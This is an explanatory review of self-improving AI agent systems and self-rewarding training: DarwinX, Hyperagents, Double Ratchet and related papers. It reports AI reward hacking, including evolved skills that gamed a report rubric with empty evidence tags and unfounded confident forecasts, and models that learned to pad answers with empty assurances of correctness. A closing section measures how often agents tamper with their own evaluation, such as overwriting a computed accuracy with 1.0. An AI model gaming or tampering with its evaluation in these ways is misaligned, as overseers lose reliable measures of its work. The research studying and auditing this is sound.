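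DarwinX selects parents by adding up the net gains along each agent's line of descent. It usually picks the confirmed agent with the highest total, but sometimes picks from the wider archive. Comparing raw scores would be misleading because DarwinX screens different agents on different subsets of tasks. Under this rule, a descendant inherits credit for its ancestors' gains, which is almost the reverse of the clade rule, where an ancestor gets credit for what its descendants achieve. A possible weakness is that small lucky gains add up along a lineage, which is presumably why the re-tests matter.

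DarwinX can also merge the changes from several lineages. It keeps a merged agent only if that agent solves every task that at least one of its parents could solve. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies one parent at a time, so it cannot directly combine two specialists.

### What DarwinX gained

The results in *DarwinX* vary widely with how much the final test differed from the tasks used in the search. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the score with GPT-5.5 rose from 75.5% to 83.2%, but the search used the same 89 tasks. The evolved harness also ran at high effort, while the original ran at the model's default effort setting, so some of the gain may not come from the harness.

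On TerminalWorld, the score on the training tasks used for screening rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 held-out tasks, the number solved with Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 25 to 28, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.45). Four specialised versions each solved between 24 and 27 of these held-out tasks, and a merged version solved 28. Dai and colleagues take this as support for keeping a varied archive, although the merged version solved only one more task than the best specialised version.

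The largest gain was on WebArena-Infinity, which tests agents on simulated web applications. The search used 300 artificial tasks graded by a language model, and the final test used 1,260 separate tasks with fixed checking programs. The score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any success by forbidden means as a failure. This is good evidence that the changes carried over to new tasks. But Monet began as a coding agent and was poor at using a browser, and an existing browser harness with the same model scored 86.1%, so much of the gain was catching up to existing tools. In this run, the system also tried repeatedly to merge lineages but rejected every merge.

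Dai and colleagues did not evolve a harness on SWE-bench Verified, because the score available during the search measured whether an agent finished its run, not whether its code passed the official tests. The search could have steadily raised that score by producing agents that finished more often, even if their code passed no more of the tests. The team instead ran the Terminal-Bench harness unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a harness designed for code repair.

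None of these experiments shows that the DarwinX rules are better than the earlier ones. Dai and colleagues did not compare their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine or test the archive, parent selection and merging separately. Of the three papers, only the one on the Darwin Gödel Machine includes a test that changes the choice of parent and nothing else.

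## Hyperagents: letting the system rewrite how parents are chosen

*Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026 and have since revised, lets agents rewrite two procedures that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. In all the experiments, agents can change how the system decides what to improve. In one small side experiment, they can also change how it chooses parents. This experiment directly tests whether a system does better when it can rewrite its own selection rule.

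### One program for both jobs

If people write the meta agent and it never changes, the system can only make the kinds of improvement that agent can propose. Adding a second meta agent to improve the first would only move the limit up a level, and a third would do the same. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by combining the task agent and the meta agent in a single program, which they call a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code.

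The first hyperagent's task agent calls a language model once and returns the response. Its meta agent has a shell tool and a file editor, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code in a given folder. The archive works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The table shows what the system could edit in the main experiments and in the side experiment on parent selection.

| Part | Main experiments | Selection experiment |
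|---|---|---|
| Task agent and meta agent (prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow, number of model calls) | Editable | Editable |
| Parent selection rule | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for adding a child to the archive | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evaluator and task data | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of turns | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues kept parent selection fixed in the main experiments for safety and comparability, and because they could not otherwise have told how much of a gain came from the editable meta agent.

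The released code enforces part of this boundary when it rebuilds an agent. According to its documentation, HyperAgents' *generate loop*, the program first removes any edit to the folder that holds the benchmarks, then applies the ancestors' remaining edits in order. A meta agent can therefore edit the benchmark code, but its descendants won't inherit the change.

### What an editable meta agent adds

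The main experiments used two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which a simulator then uses to train a four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The scores below are medians of five runs on held-out tests, after 100 turns.

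| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than the version with a fixed meta agent on both tasks. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant on either.

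The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference. The first hyperagent scores zero because its answers are in the wrong format, and correcting the format alone would bring a large gain. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was still right 49% of the time. The fixed meta agent usually failed to make even this correction in 100 turns, probably because its instruction contains no mention of earlier results. The GitHub user zby also points this out in a note on the released code. The program passes the location of past evaluations to the meta agent, which then leaves it out of the prompt.

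The comparison is therefore with a meta agent that had almost no information to work from. Editable meta agents soon added code to read past results, track scores and keep notes for later versions. One note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced but less accurate. An engineer could have pointed the first meta agent to the results by adding one line to its prompt. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, in which people wrote a step that reads the results, performed nearly as well as the full system. The experiment shows that the system can do some of this engineering itself, but not that it does it better than people.

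Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improved meta agents helped on an unseen task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most. Gains in later generations counted for less, with a child's gain weighted at 60% and a grandchild's at 36%. They then froze each hyperagent's meta agent and let it modify the task agent for 50 turns. They measured improvement as the difference in held-out accuracy between the best new task agent and the starting one.

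| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This is the paper's best evidence that the meta agents learned something general. All five transferred meta agents produced large gains, almost none of which depended on the task agents that came with them. But the first hyperagent again started with the wrong answer format and a nearly blind meta agent. When Zhang and colleagues let it edit its own meta agent on the grading task for 200 turns, it reached 0.610 accuracy without any transfer. Transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 under the same conditions, and the difference was not significant. Transfer clearly saved time, but it may not have raised the accuracy the system could eventually reach.

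### Handing parent selection to the newest agent

In the side experiment, each agent's code also contained a function that chooses parents. At the start, this function picked at random from the working agents in the archive. The meta agent could rewrite it along with everything else, and each turn went as follows:

1. The outer loop finds the agent that it most recently added to the archive.
2. That agent's selection function reads the archive and picks one or more parents.
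3. Each parent's meta agent writes a child, which may have a different selection function.
4. The fixed evaluator scores the child, and the outer loop adds it to the archive if it works.

Zhang and colleagues compared this version with one that always chose parents at random and one that always used their handcrafted formula, which favours high-scoring parents with few children. They ran each version five times on paper review and robot reward design. The scores are held-out results averaged over the two tasks, and the first hyperagent scored 0.030.

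| Parent selection | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Handcrafted formula | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* made the result sound firmer than it is, reporting that the system's own strategies beat random selection but had not caught up with hand-designed ones, without mentioning the lack of significance. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary, although they also describe the order of the three medians as a consistent trend.

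Most of the improvement did not depend on a good selection rule. With parents chosen at random, the score still rose from 0.030 to 0.428, about four fifths of the gain achieved with the handcrafted formula. The formula added only about 0.1 more, so the experiment had to detect a fairly small effect.

### What five runs can show

The intervals in the table are less informative than they look, because each one simply runs from the worst of the five runs to the best. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew five results at random from the five runs, with repeats allowed, noted the median, and did this 1,000 times. The interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of those medians. But with only five runs, the lowest result is drawn at least three times, and so becomes the median, in about 6% of draws. That is more than 2.5%, so the interval still includes it,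 and the same is true of the highest result. The transfer experiment confirms this, since the paper lists its individual runs and every interval matches the lowest and highest of them.

The intervals therefore almost certainly give the worst and best run of each version. At least three of the five runs with editable selection scored 0.491 or more, higher than any run with random selection. But the worst run with editable selection (0.387) and the worst with the handcrafted formula (0.384) both scored lower than any run with random selection. A more selective rule may raise the typical score but make an occasional poor run worse, perhaps because the search commits early to an unpromising branch. Five runs are too few to tell whether this pattern is due to chance.

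The significance test could have detected only a very consistent advantage. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the runs of two versions and ranks the differences. With five pairs, the exact one-sided form of the test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the same version wins every pair, and the exact two-sided form cannot give one below 0.0625. If the editable version would win 80% of such pairs, it would win all five only about a third of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect the advantage.

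The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that the selection rule doesn't matter. The order of the medians is weak evidence that it does, because three equally good versions would produce this order one time in six.

### The rules the system wrote

In every run, the meta agent replaced random selection within the first few turns, each time with a version of upper-confidence-bound (UCB) selection. UCB comes from a standard problem in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far can overlook a better one that has had only a few tries. UCB adds a bonus to each machine's average payout and picks the machine with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a machine is played more often.

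The system's version treats agents as the machines and children as the tries:

total = normalised score + w × √( ln(all children + 1) / (this agent's children + 1) )

Here w is the exploration weight, which sets how much the bonus counts, and "all children" is the total number of children of agents in the archive. Suppose that total is 15. Agent A has a normalised score of 0.70 and eight children, and agent B has a normalised score of 0.50 and one child.

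| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Bonus before weighting | √(ln 16 / 9) = 0.56 | √(ln 16 / 2) = 1.18 |
| Total with w = 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Total with w = 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With a weight of 0.3, the rule narrowly selects A, the better agent, but at 0.42 it selects B because B has had so few children. After B has one more child, its total falls to 0.91 and the rule selects A again. The outcome depends heavily on the weight, which the meta agent also has to choose.

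The formula leaves out an important part of the original method. Each play of a slot machine updates the gambler's estimate of its average payout, and the bonus reflects how uncertain that estimate still is. In the system's version, the first term is the agent's own test score, which stays the same however its children turn out. If all eight of A's children fail, A's bonus shrinks but its score stays at 0.70. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule, which people wrote, takes descendants into account by pooling their test results.

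The meta agent also wrote rules based on softmax sampling, which picks parents at random but gives higher scorers a better chance. Each agent's chance is proportional to e^(score / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Agent A would have an 88% chance and B 12% at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 55% and 45% at a temperature of 1. Later versions adjusted the temperature based on the archive's size and the search's recent progress.

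Several runs added a check for stagnation. One such check multiplies the exploration weight by 1.4 whenever the variance of the scores falls below 0.01. In the example above, that would raise the weight from 0.3 to 0.42 and switch the choice from A to B. But variance can also be low while scores are improving. If the check covered four successive agents with scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the variance would be about 0.003, and the check would raise the exploration weight even though the search was going well.

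Late in the runs, some rules added together a score and bonuses for exploration, diversity and recency, then multiplied the sum by a further bonus for top performers. Each term has settings that people normally tune over many runs. Zhang and colleagues think the rules' complexity and sensitivity to these settings explain why they did not beat the team's own two-factor formula. They also report that the system did not consistently settle on a strong rule across runs.

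### Why the editable version was at a disadvantage

The editable version had to start from random selection, while the handcrafted version used a good formula from the first turn. The editable version's lower median therefore doesn't show that editing a selection rule does harm. A fairer test would let the system start from the handcrafted formula and edit it. A score above 0.532 would suggest that the system can improve a good rule, and a lower score would suggest that it tends to make one worse. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

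Using the newest agent's rule can also undo an improvement to selection, because a child inherits its code from its parent, not from the agent that chose the parent. Suppose agent 20 has a good UCB rule, and this rule picks agent 3, which still selects at random. The child, agent 21, starts with a copy of agent 3's code. Unless the meta agent rewrites the selection function again, agent 21 will pick the next parent at random, and agent 20's better rule will remain in the archive unused. A rule that often returns to neglected branches is particularly likely to bring back an old rule in this way.

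The loop also has no way to reward a good selection rule. An agent's score depends on its paper reviews and reward functions, so a better rule doesn't raise the score of the agent that contains it. The benefit goes to whichever agents the rule picks, which may belong to a different branch. Agents with good rules are no more likely to become parents than agents with bad ones, except by coincidence. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, by contrast, evaluated changes by the rewards that followed them, including changes to how the learner modified itself. In *Hyperagents*, the selection rule improves only through the meta agent's judgement when it edits the code.

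Letting the highest-scoring agent choose the parents would probably make the rule change less often, but it wouldn't solve this problem, since an agent can be excellent at reviewing papers and still have a poor selection rule. The experiment would need to keep the rule separate from the agents, try each rule for a number of turns and compare the improvement per turn. That would take a lot of compute, because a single turn gives very little evidence about how good a rule is.

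Broken code is a more ordinary risk, and one that a fixed selection rule avoids. In March 2026, an outside programmer, Ryuketsukami, proposed a set of changes to the released code, titled *improve*. Ryuketsukami pointed out that a syntax error in the selection function makes every attempt to pick a parent fail. The program wastes time by trying up to ten times, setting up a new container for each try, and failing in the same way.

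Because the evaluator stayed fixed, a bad selection rule could waste turns but could not change the standard for a good paper review or reward function. In the released code, the option to edit parent selection is off by default. When it is on, the selection function runs inside a container, according to the documentation for HyperAgents' *generate loop*. Ryuketsukami describes the program copying the archive into that container. If nothing is copied back except the choice of parent, a function that altered the scores could misdirect the search for that turn but would leave the stored scores unchanged.

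### Recall or invention

Zhang and colleagues say the system recreated classic selection algorithms by itself, and they take the repeated appearance of UCB as a sign that the meta agent recognises a broadly useful principle. A simpler explanation is that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the language model that wrote the changes, reproduced UCB from its training data. UCB and softmax sampling appear in many textbooks and code repositories, which that data very likely included.

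The timing supports this explanation. A few turns provide almost no evidence about which selection rule works best, so the meta agent can't have chosen UCB by comparing alternatives. If it had, its first attempts would probably also have varied more across the five runs.

The system may also have had a hint. According to zby's note, when editing is switched on, the released code gives the agent a description that includes instructions to preserve diversity and keep stepping stones for later progress. This is one person's reading of the code, and the experiment may have used a different version. If the agents did receive such a description, they had information from the start that the researchers did not want random selection, and roughly what should replace it.

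The system still did some of the work itself. Nobody gave it the formula, and it had to decide to count children as tries, write code that worked with the archive and add adjustments for this setting. Human engineers spend much of their time fitting known methods to new problems, and STOP's improvers did something similar when they proposed simulated annealing. But adapting a known method is much weaker evidence of open-ended self-improvement than finding a better one, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such systems can reliably find rules that outperform carefully handcrafted ones.

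A rule can be useful regardless of where it came from, so researchers could freeze the final rule from each of the five runs, use it from the first turn in new runs on other tasks, and compare it with the handcrafted formula. This would remove both the random start and the repeated return of old rules. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on *Hyperagents* and also has five runs for each condition, instead uses the handcrafted formula throughout.

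## Evolving the metric when reference answers are scarce

The evaluator in *Hyperagents* stays fixed, but some systems replace theirs during the search. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does this only after checking the new evaluator against trusted labels. For some jobs, such as writing analysts' reports, trusted labels are scarce and no reliable automatic test exists. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Hyperagents*, describes Double Ratchet, a system for these cases. One of its loops evolves a metric, starting from ten examples with reference answers. The other evolves the agent's skills, which are written advice that a language model can look up when it attempts a task. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, doesn't change.

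### A metric made of fault detectors

Each detector looks for one kind of fault, such as a program crash or a database query missing a necessary GROUP BY clause. It reports a fault, reports none or returns no verdict. Some detectors only inspect the text, some run the code, and some prompt a language model with one narrow question. A metric combines several detectors with a logical rule, such as "fail the answer if any of these finds a fault" or "fail it if at least two of these three do". A pass therefore means only that the metric did not detect the kinds of fault its detectors look for.

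Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a language model that grades another model's work may share that model's weaknesses. Simple detectors tend to make different mistakes, and people can read the finished metric.

People first write 9 to 11 detectors for each task. The metric loop then groups answers that the current metric wrongly passed, along with answers on which the detectors disagreed or gave no verdict, and a language model writes a new detector for each recurring fault. A new detector must catch at least half of its group without flagging answers known to be good, and most fail this test. The finished metrics used only one to three detectors each, so the loop helped mainly by choosing a good combination rather than by accumulating detectors.

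### Three sets of data and a selection rule

| Set | Number of tasks | Reference | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59 to 73 | None | Shows where detectors disagree, and gives the agent practice |
| Development | 10 | Reference answers | Selects the metric |
| Test | 40 to 48 | Unit tests, official comparison or rubric | Measures the result |

The development set contains five clear failures and five good answers. A language model labels them by comparing them with the reference answers. The metric loop then gives each candidate metric a score:

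S = A_dev × A_train^w − λ × C

A_dev is the share of development labels the metric matches. A_train is how often it matches the majority of detectors on the unlabelled training answers. C is the metric's size, and w and λ are constants.

Suppose metric A agrees with nine of the ten labels and 60% of the majority verdicts, while metric B agrees with eight labels and 90% of the verdicts. Ignoring size, when w is 1, the value for the two programming tasks, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.72. When w is 0.25, the value for reports, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.78. The majority verdict is meant to stop the loop from choosing a metric that fits the ten labels but behaves erratically elsewhere. But it doesn't measure accuracy, since most of the detectors could miss the same fault.

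The loop rejects any candidate that returns no usable verdict on the labelled examples, and any that passes everything, fails everything or never returns a verdict.

The metric loop never reads the test set, but the skill loop uses test results to decide when to undo changes to its skills. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that no loop reads the test set. The skill loop rarely undid changes, so the effect is probably small, but the agent did have slightly more trusted information than the ten labels.

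### Most of the gain, even with a poor metric

Zhang and colleagues built Double Ratchet, which alternates between improving the metric and improving the skills. Their baseline ran the same skill loop but used the trusted score. They calculated how much of the baseline's gain Double Ratchet kept, comparing the best round of each and averaging over three runs.

| Task | Trusted score | Score without skills | Share of gain kept |
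|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions (MBPP+) | Hidden unit tests | 0.27 | 106% |
| Database queries (Spider 2.0-Snow) | Comparison with correct results | 0.285 | 110% |
| Analysts' reports | Rubric written by people | 0.56 | 88% |

The first two differences are within the noise. Using the best round also makes the two systems look more alike. A single round's score has a sampling error of about five points. If the true score stayed the same for 20 rounds, the highest of the 20 scores would therefore be about nine points too high on average. True gains of 20 and 10 points would be measured as 29 and 19, and the share kept would rise from 50% to 66%.

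For database queries, the evolved metric agreed with the correct verdicts 50% of the time, no better than chance. A metric that marked every query wrong would probably have agreed more often, because the unaided model got most of them wrong. The agent still kept the full gain. Zhang and colleagues explain that a failed attempt passes its error message to the skill loop, and the message is useful even if the verdict is wrong. The high shares in the table are therefore good evidence that the agent can learn from practice without a trusted score, but weak evidence that the metric was accurate.

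The method did produce an accurate metric in an earlier version of the query experiment, when most of the failed queries didn't compile. That metric agreed with the correct verdicts 85% of the time. After the researchers gave the model full descriptions of the database tables, its remaining mistakes were mostly queries that ran normally but returned wrong values, which the detectors could not catch.

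### What happened without the guards

Zhang and colleagues also ran the report task without the two guards. In all three runs, the loop settled on a detector that almost never found a fault and had a perfect selection score. The resulting metric passed 94% to 100% of the agent's training attempts, compared with 75% to 83% for the guarded version.

The failure did not lower the agent's test scores, because the agent could still learn from practice and the test did not depend on the evolved metric. Anyone watching only those scores would have missed the failure. It would have done damage later if somebody had used the metric to decide which reports were good enough to send to a client.

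Removing the rules for admitting and retiring detectors caused no such collapse. The selection rule never chose the bad detectors, and the collection did not become bloated. By contrast, the team had earlier found that weak skills do harm because the agent may look them up and follow them.

### A gamed rubric and a judge that misread the format

The rubric for reports awarded points for evidence tags, which link a statement to its source. Some evolved skills contained instructions to write the tag in place of the number it was meant to support. At the peak, about 30% of the tags had no value beside them. Other skills encouraged confident forecasts with no basis, which satisfied a criterion about style. The rubric score rose by 0.26, partly because of these tricks. They gamed a fixed rubric that people had written, so evolved metrics are not the only ones with this weakness.

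Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model outside both loops, compared the new reports with ones the agent had written before it had any skills. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The older report won 88% of the decided pairs. In its written reasons, the judge mentioned unfilled placeholders and invented conviction.

Zhang and colleagues added a detector for tags without a nearby number and rewrote the feedback the agent received. The share of empty tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose to 0.85. But the new reports won only 12.6% of the decided pairs, up from 12.2% before the repair. The judge was now penalizing the tags themselves, which the task required and which another program would later turn into readable citations. The team explained this format in the judge's instructions and reran it on the same stored pairs.

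| Share of decided pairs won by the new reports | General instructions | Instructions that explain the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The judge's first warning was partly right, because the empty tags were a real fault, but most of the 88% came from its bias against the format. Its written reasons were more useful than the win rate, which hardly changed once the fault was gone.

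The rise from 51.5% to 77.0% is a fair comparison because the team applied the judge's new instructions to both the old and the repaired reports. Rewriting the instructions after an unwelcome verdict would normally be suspicious, but the format requirement already existed. The 77.0% figure alone is less reliable because it depends on the wording of the instructions and on a judge from the same family as the agent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can change when only the judge has changed. Human readers could have checked which instructions better matched what they wanted, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

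### Training a model on its own verdicts

Another way to manage without labels is to train a language model on the scores it gives its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 70B. The model scored its own responses to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. After three rounds, it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and it had also become a better judge. But that leaderboard also uses a language model as its judge, so some of the gain could have come from learning to produce answers that such judges score highly.

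A successor, Meta-Rewarding, addressed the risk that a judge stops improving and the model learns to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the same model also graded its own judgements and trained on those grades, with a separate correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

Later studies used questions with known answers, so researchers could hide the answers from the model and still measure its real accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The reward was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching training with the real answers. When training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while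 the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer must be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) ran another experiment on GSM8K, making a Qwen3 model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Training the model on its own verdicts raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

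Zhou shows why a judge can overstate accuracy so much when few answers are right. The gap between reported and real accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. If 20% of answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 90% of the wrong ones, the reported accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%. With reasoning allowed, real accuracy was much higher and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. High accuracy doesn't protect a model permanently, though, since the one that Rentschler and Roberts trained was over 90% accurate before it collapsed.

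Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing another worked much better than adding judges. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, and Zhou found that training with this kind of judge prevented the problem from developing. The method requires a judge that can solve the task and a task with a single answer to compare, so it would be little use for analysts' reports.

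### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also generate many answers to a question and reward those that match the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) presents this method because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. But suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various others otherwise. The vote usually rewards the wrong answer, and training then makes that answer more common, so the next vote is more one-sided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

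*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps on science questions, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel. Every attempt at each question gave the same answer, so both answers received the full reward.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several rewards that a model can compute from its own output and found that they eventually collapsed however the researchers tuned the training. Majority voting declined relatively slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. *Co-rewarding* (2025) offers a partial remedy by also using rephrased versions of each question. Vote accuracy stayed stable on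 three models for which ordinary majority voting declined sharply. The method would still miss an error that appears under both wordings.

A model can collapse even when its evaluator is sound. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model's success rate on competitive programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Chen and colleagues point out that the reward in this study was a genuine pass-or-fail check, so the training process alone can ruin a model. Training without labels sometimes works, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when as unsettled.

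### How small can the anchor be?

Random error is one limit on how well a small set of labels can test a metric. The accuracy measured on n randomly chosen labels has a standard error of √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the metric's true accuracy. The table applies this to a metric that gets 80% of the labels right. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 50 metrics that choose every label by coin toss would do as well.

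| Labels | Standard error | Approximate 95% range | Best of 50 coin-tossers reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 55% to 100% | 94% |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 62% to 98% | 26% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% | Almost never |

The ranges for 10 and 20 labels are rough because the usual approximation works poorly with so few. Even so, 20 labels are enough to expose a terrible metric, though not to reliably separate one that is 75% accurate from one that is 85% accurate. The last column matters more to a system that tries many metrics and keeps the best, because some of those metrics will fit the labels by luck.

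Double Ratchet uses ten labels, far fewer than this calculation suggests are needed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether so few could suffice by repeating the selection of a report metric with random subsets of the labels. Average agreement with the test labels was 87% with four labels, 88% with six and 87% with eight, compared with 85% for all ten. However, the candidates were much better than random guessing because people had written the original detectors, and a nearly optimal combination was available from the first round. Four labels may be enough to choose among good metrics, but this experiment doesn't show that they could guide a search that starts with bad ones.

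An anchor also can't constrain faults that are missing from its examples. If a fault occurs in 2% of answers, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including it, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. The empty tags were a harder case because they became common only after the skills had evolved. Even a thousand labels on older reports might have included none, so an anchor needs fresh examples as the agent's behaviour changes. More labels wouldn't have helped with the database queries either without detectors that could recognise a wrong value.

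A few reference answers can have a large effect if they are part of the training reward. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but showed the judge the real answer for a fraction of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable with 10% of answers revealed and declined only slightly with 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions.

Their reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which may help explain this because it penalizes a confident "No" very heavily. Suppose empty assurances raise that probability from 0.95 to 0.99 when the judge can't see the answer. The reward increases by about 0.04. If the judge can see the answer and gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.001, the reward is about −6.9. Even if this happens on only 1% of questions, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07, more than the assurances add. A reward that counted "Yes" verdicts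 would not penalize a confident "No" so heavily, so 1% may not be enough in other systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) similarly deals with a model that had learned to praise its own output by basing part of the reward on a rule-based check, which the judge's biases cannot affect.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled anchor. The agent and its evaluator both change while working on a single task, but the evaluator can inspect the results directly, for instance by reading the cells of a spreadsheet. A fixed reviewer compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same work and adopts the new evaluator only if its report wins regardless of which is presented first. On 600 office tasks, the success rate was 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator could not change and 42.6% for a separate method that had access to the benchmark's scores. The 1.6-point gain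 from changing the evaluator is smaller than the variation between runs, which was nearly two points. The system restarts after three rounds on each task, which leaves little time for the drift seen in long training runs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody has established how little outside information a self-improving loop needs. They cite one experiment in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

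## How often self-improving agents tamper with their own evaluation

Eurisko's H59 and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its log markers show that a self-improving system can corrupt its own evaluation, but two cases can't establish how common this is. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to measure its frequency in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They had a language model read the code changes from published runs of five systems and flag any that looked like tampering. It flagged 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system.

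The auditing model makes mistakes, and the definition of tampering includes edits that have no effect on any score, so these figures don't mean that most self-improvement is fake.

Research on reward tampering in language models goes back at least to 2024, when Denison and colleagues published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Wang and colleagues drew on that paper for some of their categories, but the models it tested are too old to show how current agents behave.

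### What the audit counts as tampering

The auditor gives each flagged edit two labels. One is the role of the affected code: execution (running a version), evaluation, selection, recording or propagation (passing material on to later iterations). The other label is the obligation that the edit breaks. Wang and colleagues list seven:

- a measurement must support the conclusion that people or programs draw from it
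- a record must match what happened
- a computation or decision must follow the required procedure
- an agent must stay within its permitted access
- protected files must keep their required contents
- a result must name the right source, version and run
- nothing required may be missing.

The edit that replaces a computed accuracy with 1.0, for example, has the role "recording" and breaks the obligation on records.

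The paper also describes tampering as a rise in measured performance without a gain in real ability, but the labels don't require this, and they don't depend on the model's intent or on whether the new version benefited. Suppose an agent adds a results log for its own use and forgets to include runs that time out. The incomplete log breaks the last obligation, even though the official score stays the same. The audit's figures therefore cover more than evaluator tampering.

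### Testing the auditors on planted edits

Real code changes aren't labelled as tampering or legitimate, so Wang and colleagues planted edits whose labels they knew. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows of model calls. For each change, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. One edit in each pair broke a specified obligation, while the other was made in the same place with the same apparent purpose but broke no obligation. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not recognise tampering by its writing style.

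In one test of 1,765 examples, the auditor judged lines that the researchers had marked. In a harder test of 1,801 examples, it had to find the suspicious lines itself among the other edits, as it would in a real audit. The table shows some results from the harder test.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
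| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on planted edits | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The share of tampering found is not enough to judge an auditor. The Qwen model found almost as much as the best models, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and fairly accurate. It was less reliable at explaining its findings. It found 74.9% of the planted tampering but gave the correct role for only 40.2%, a little over half of the cases it found.

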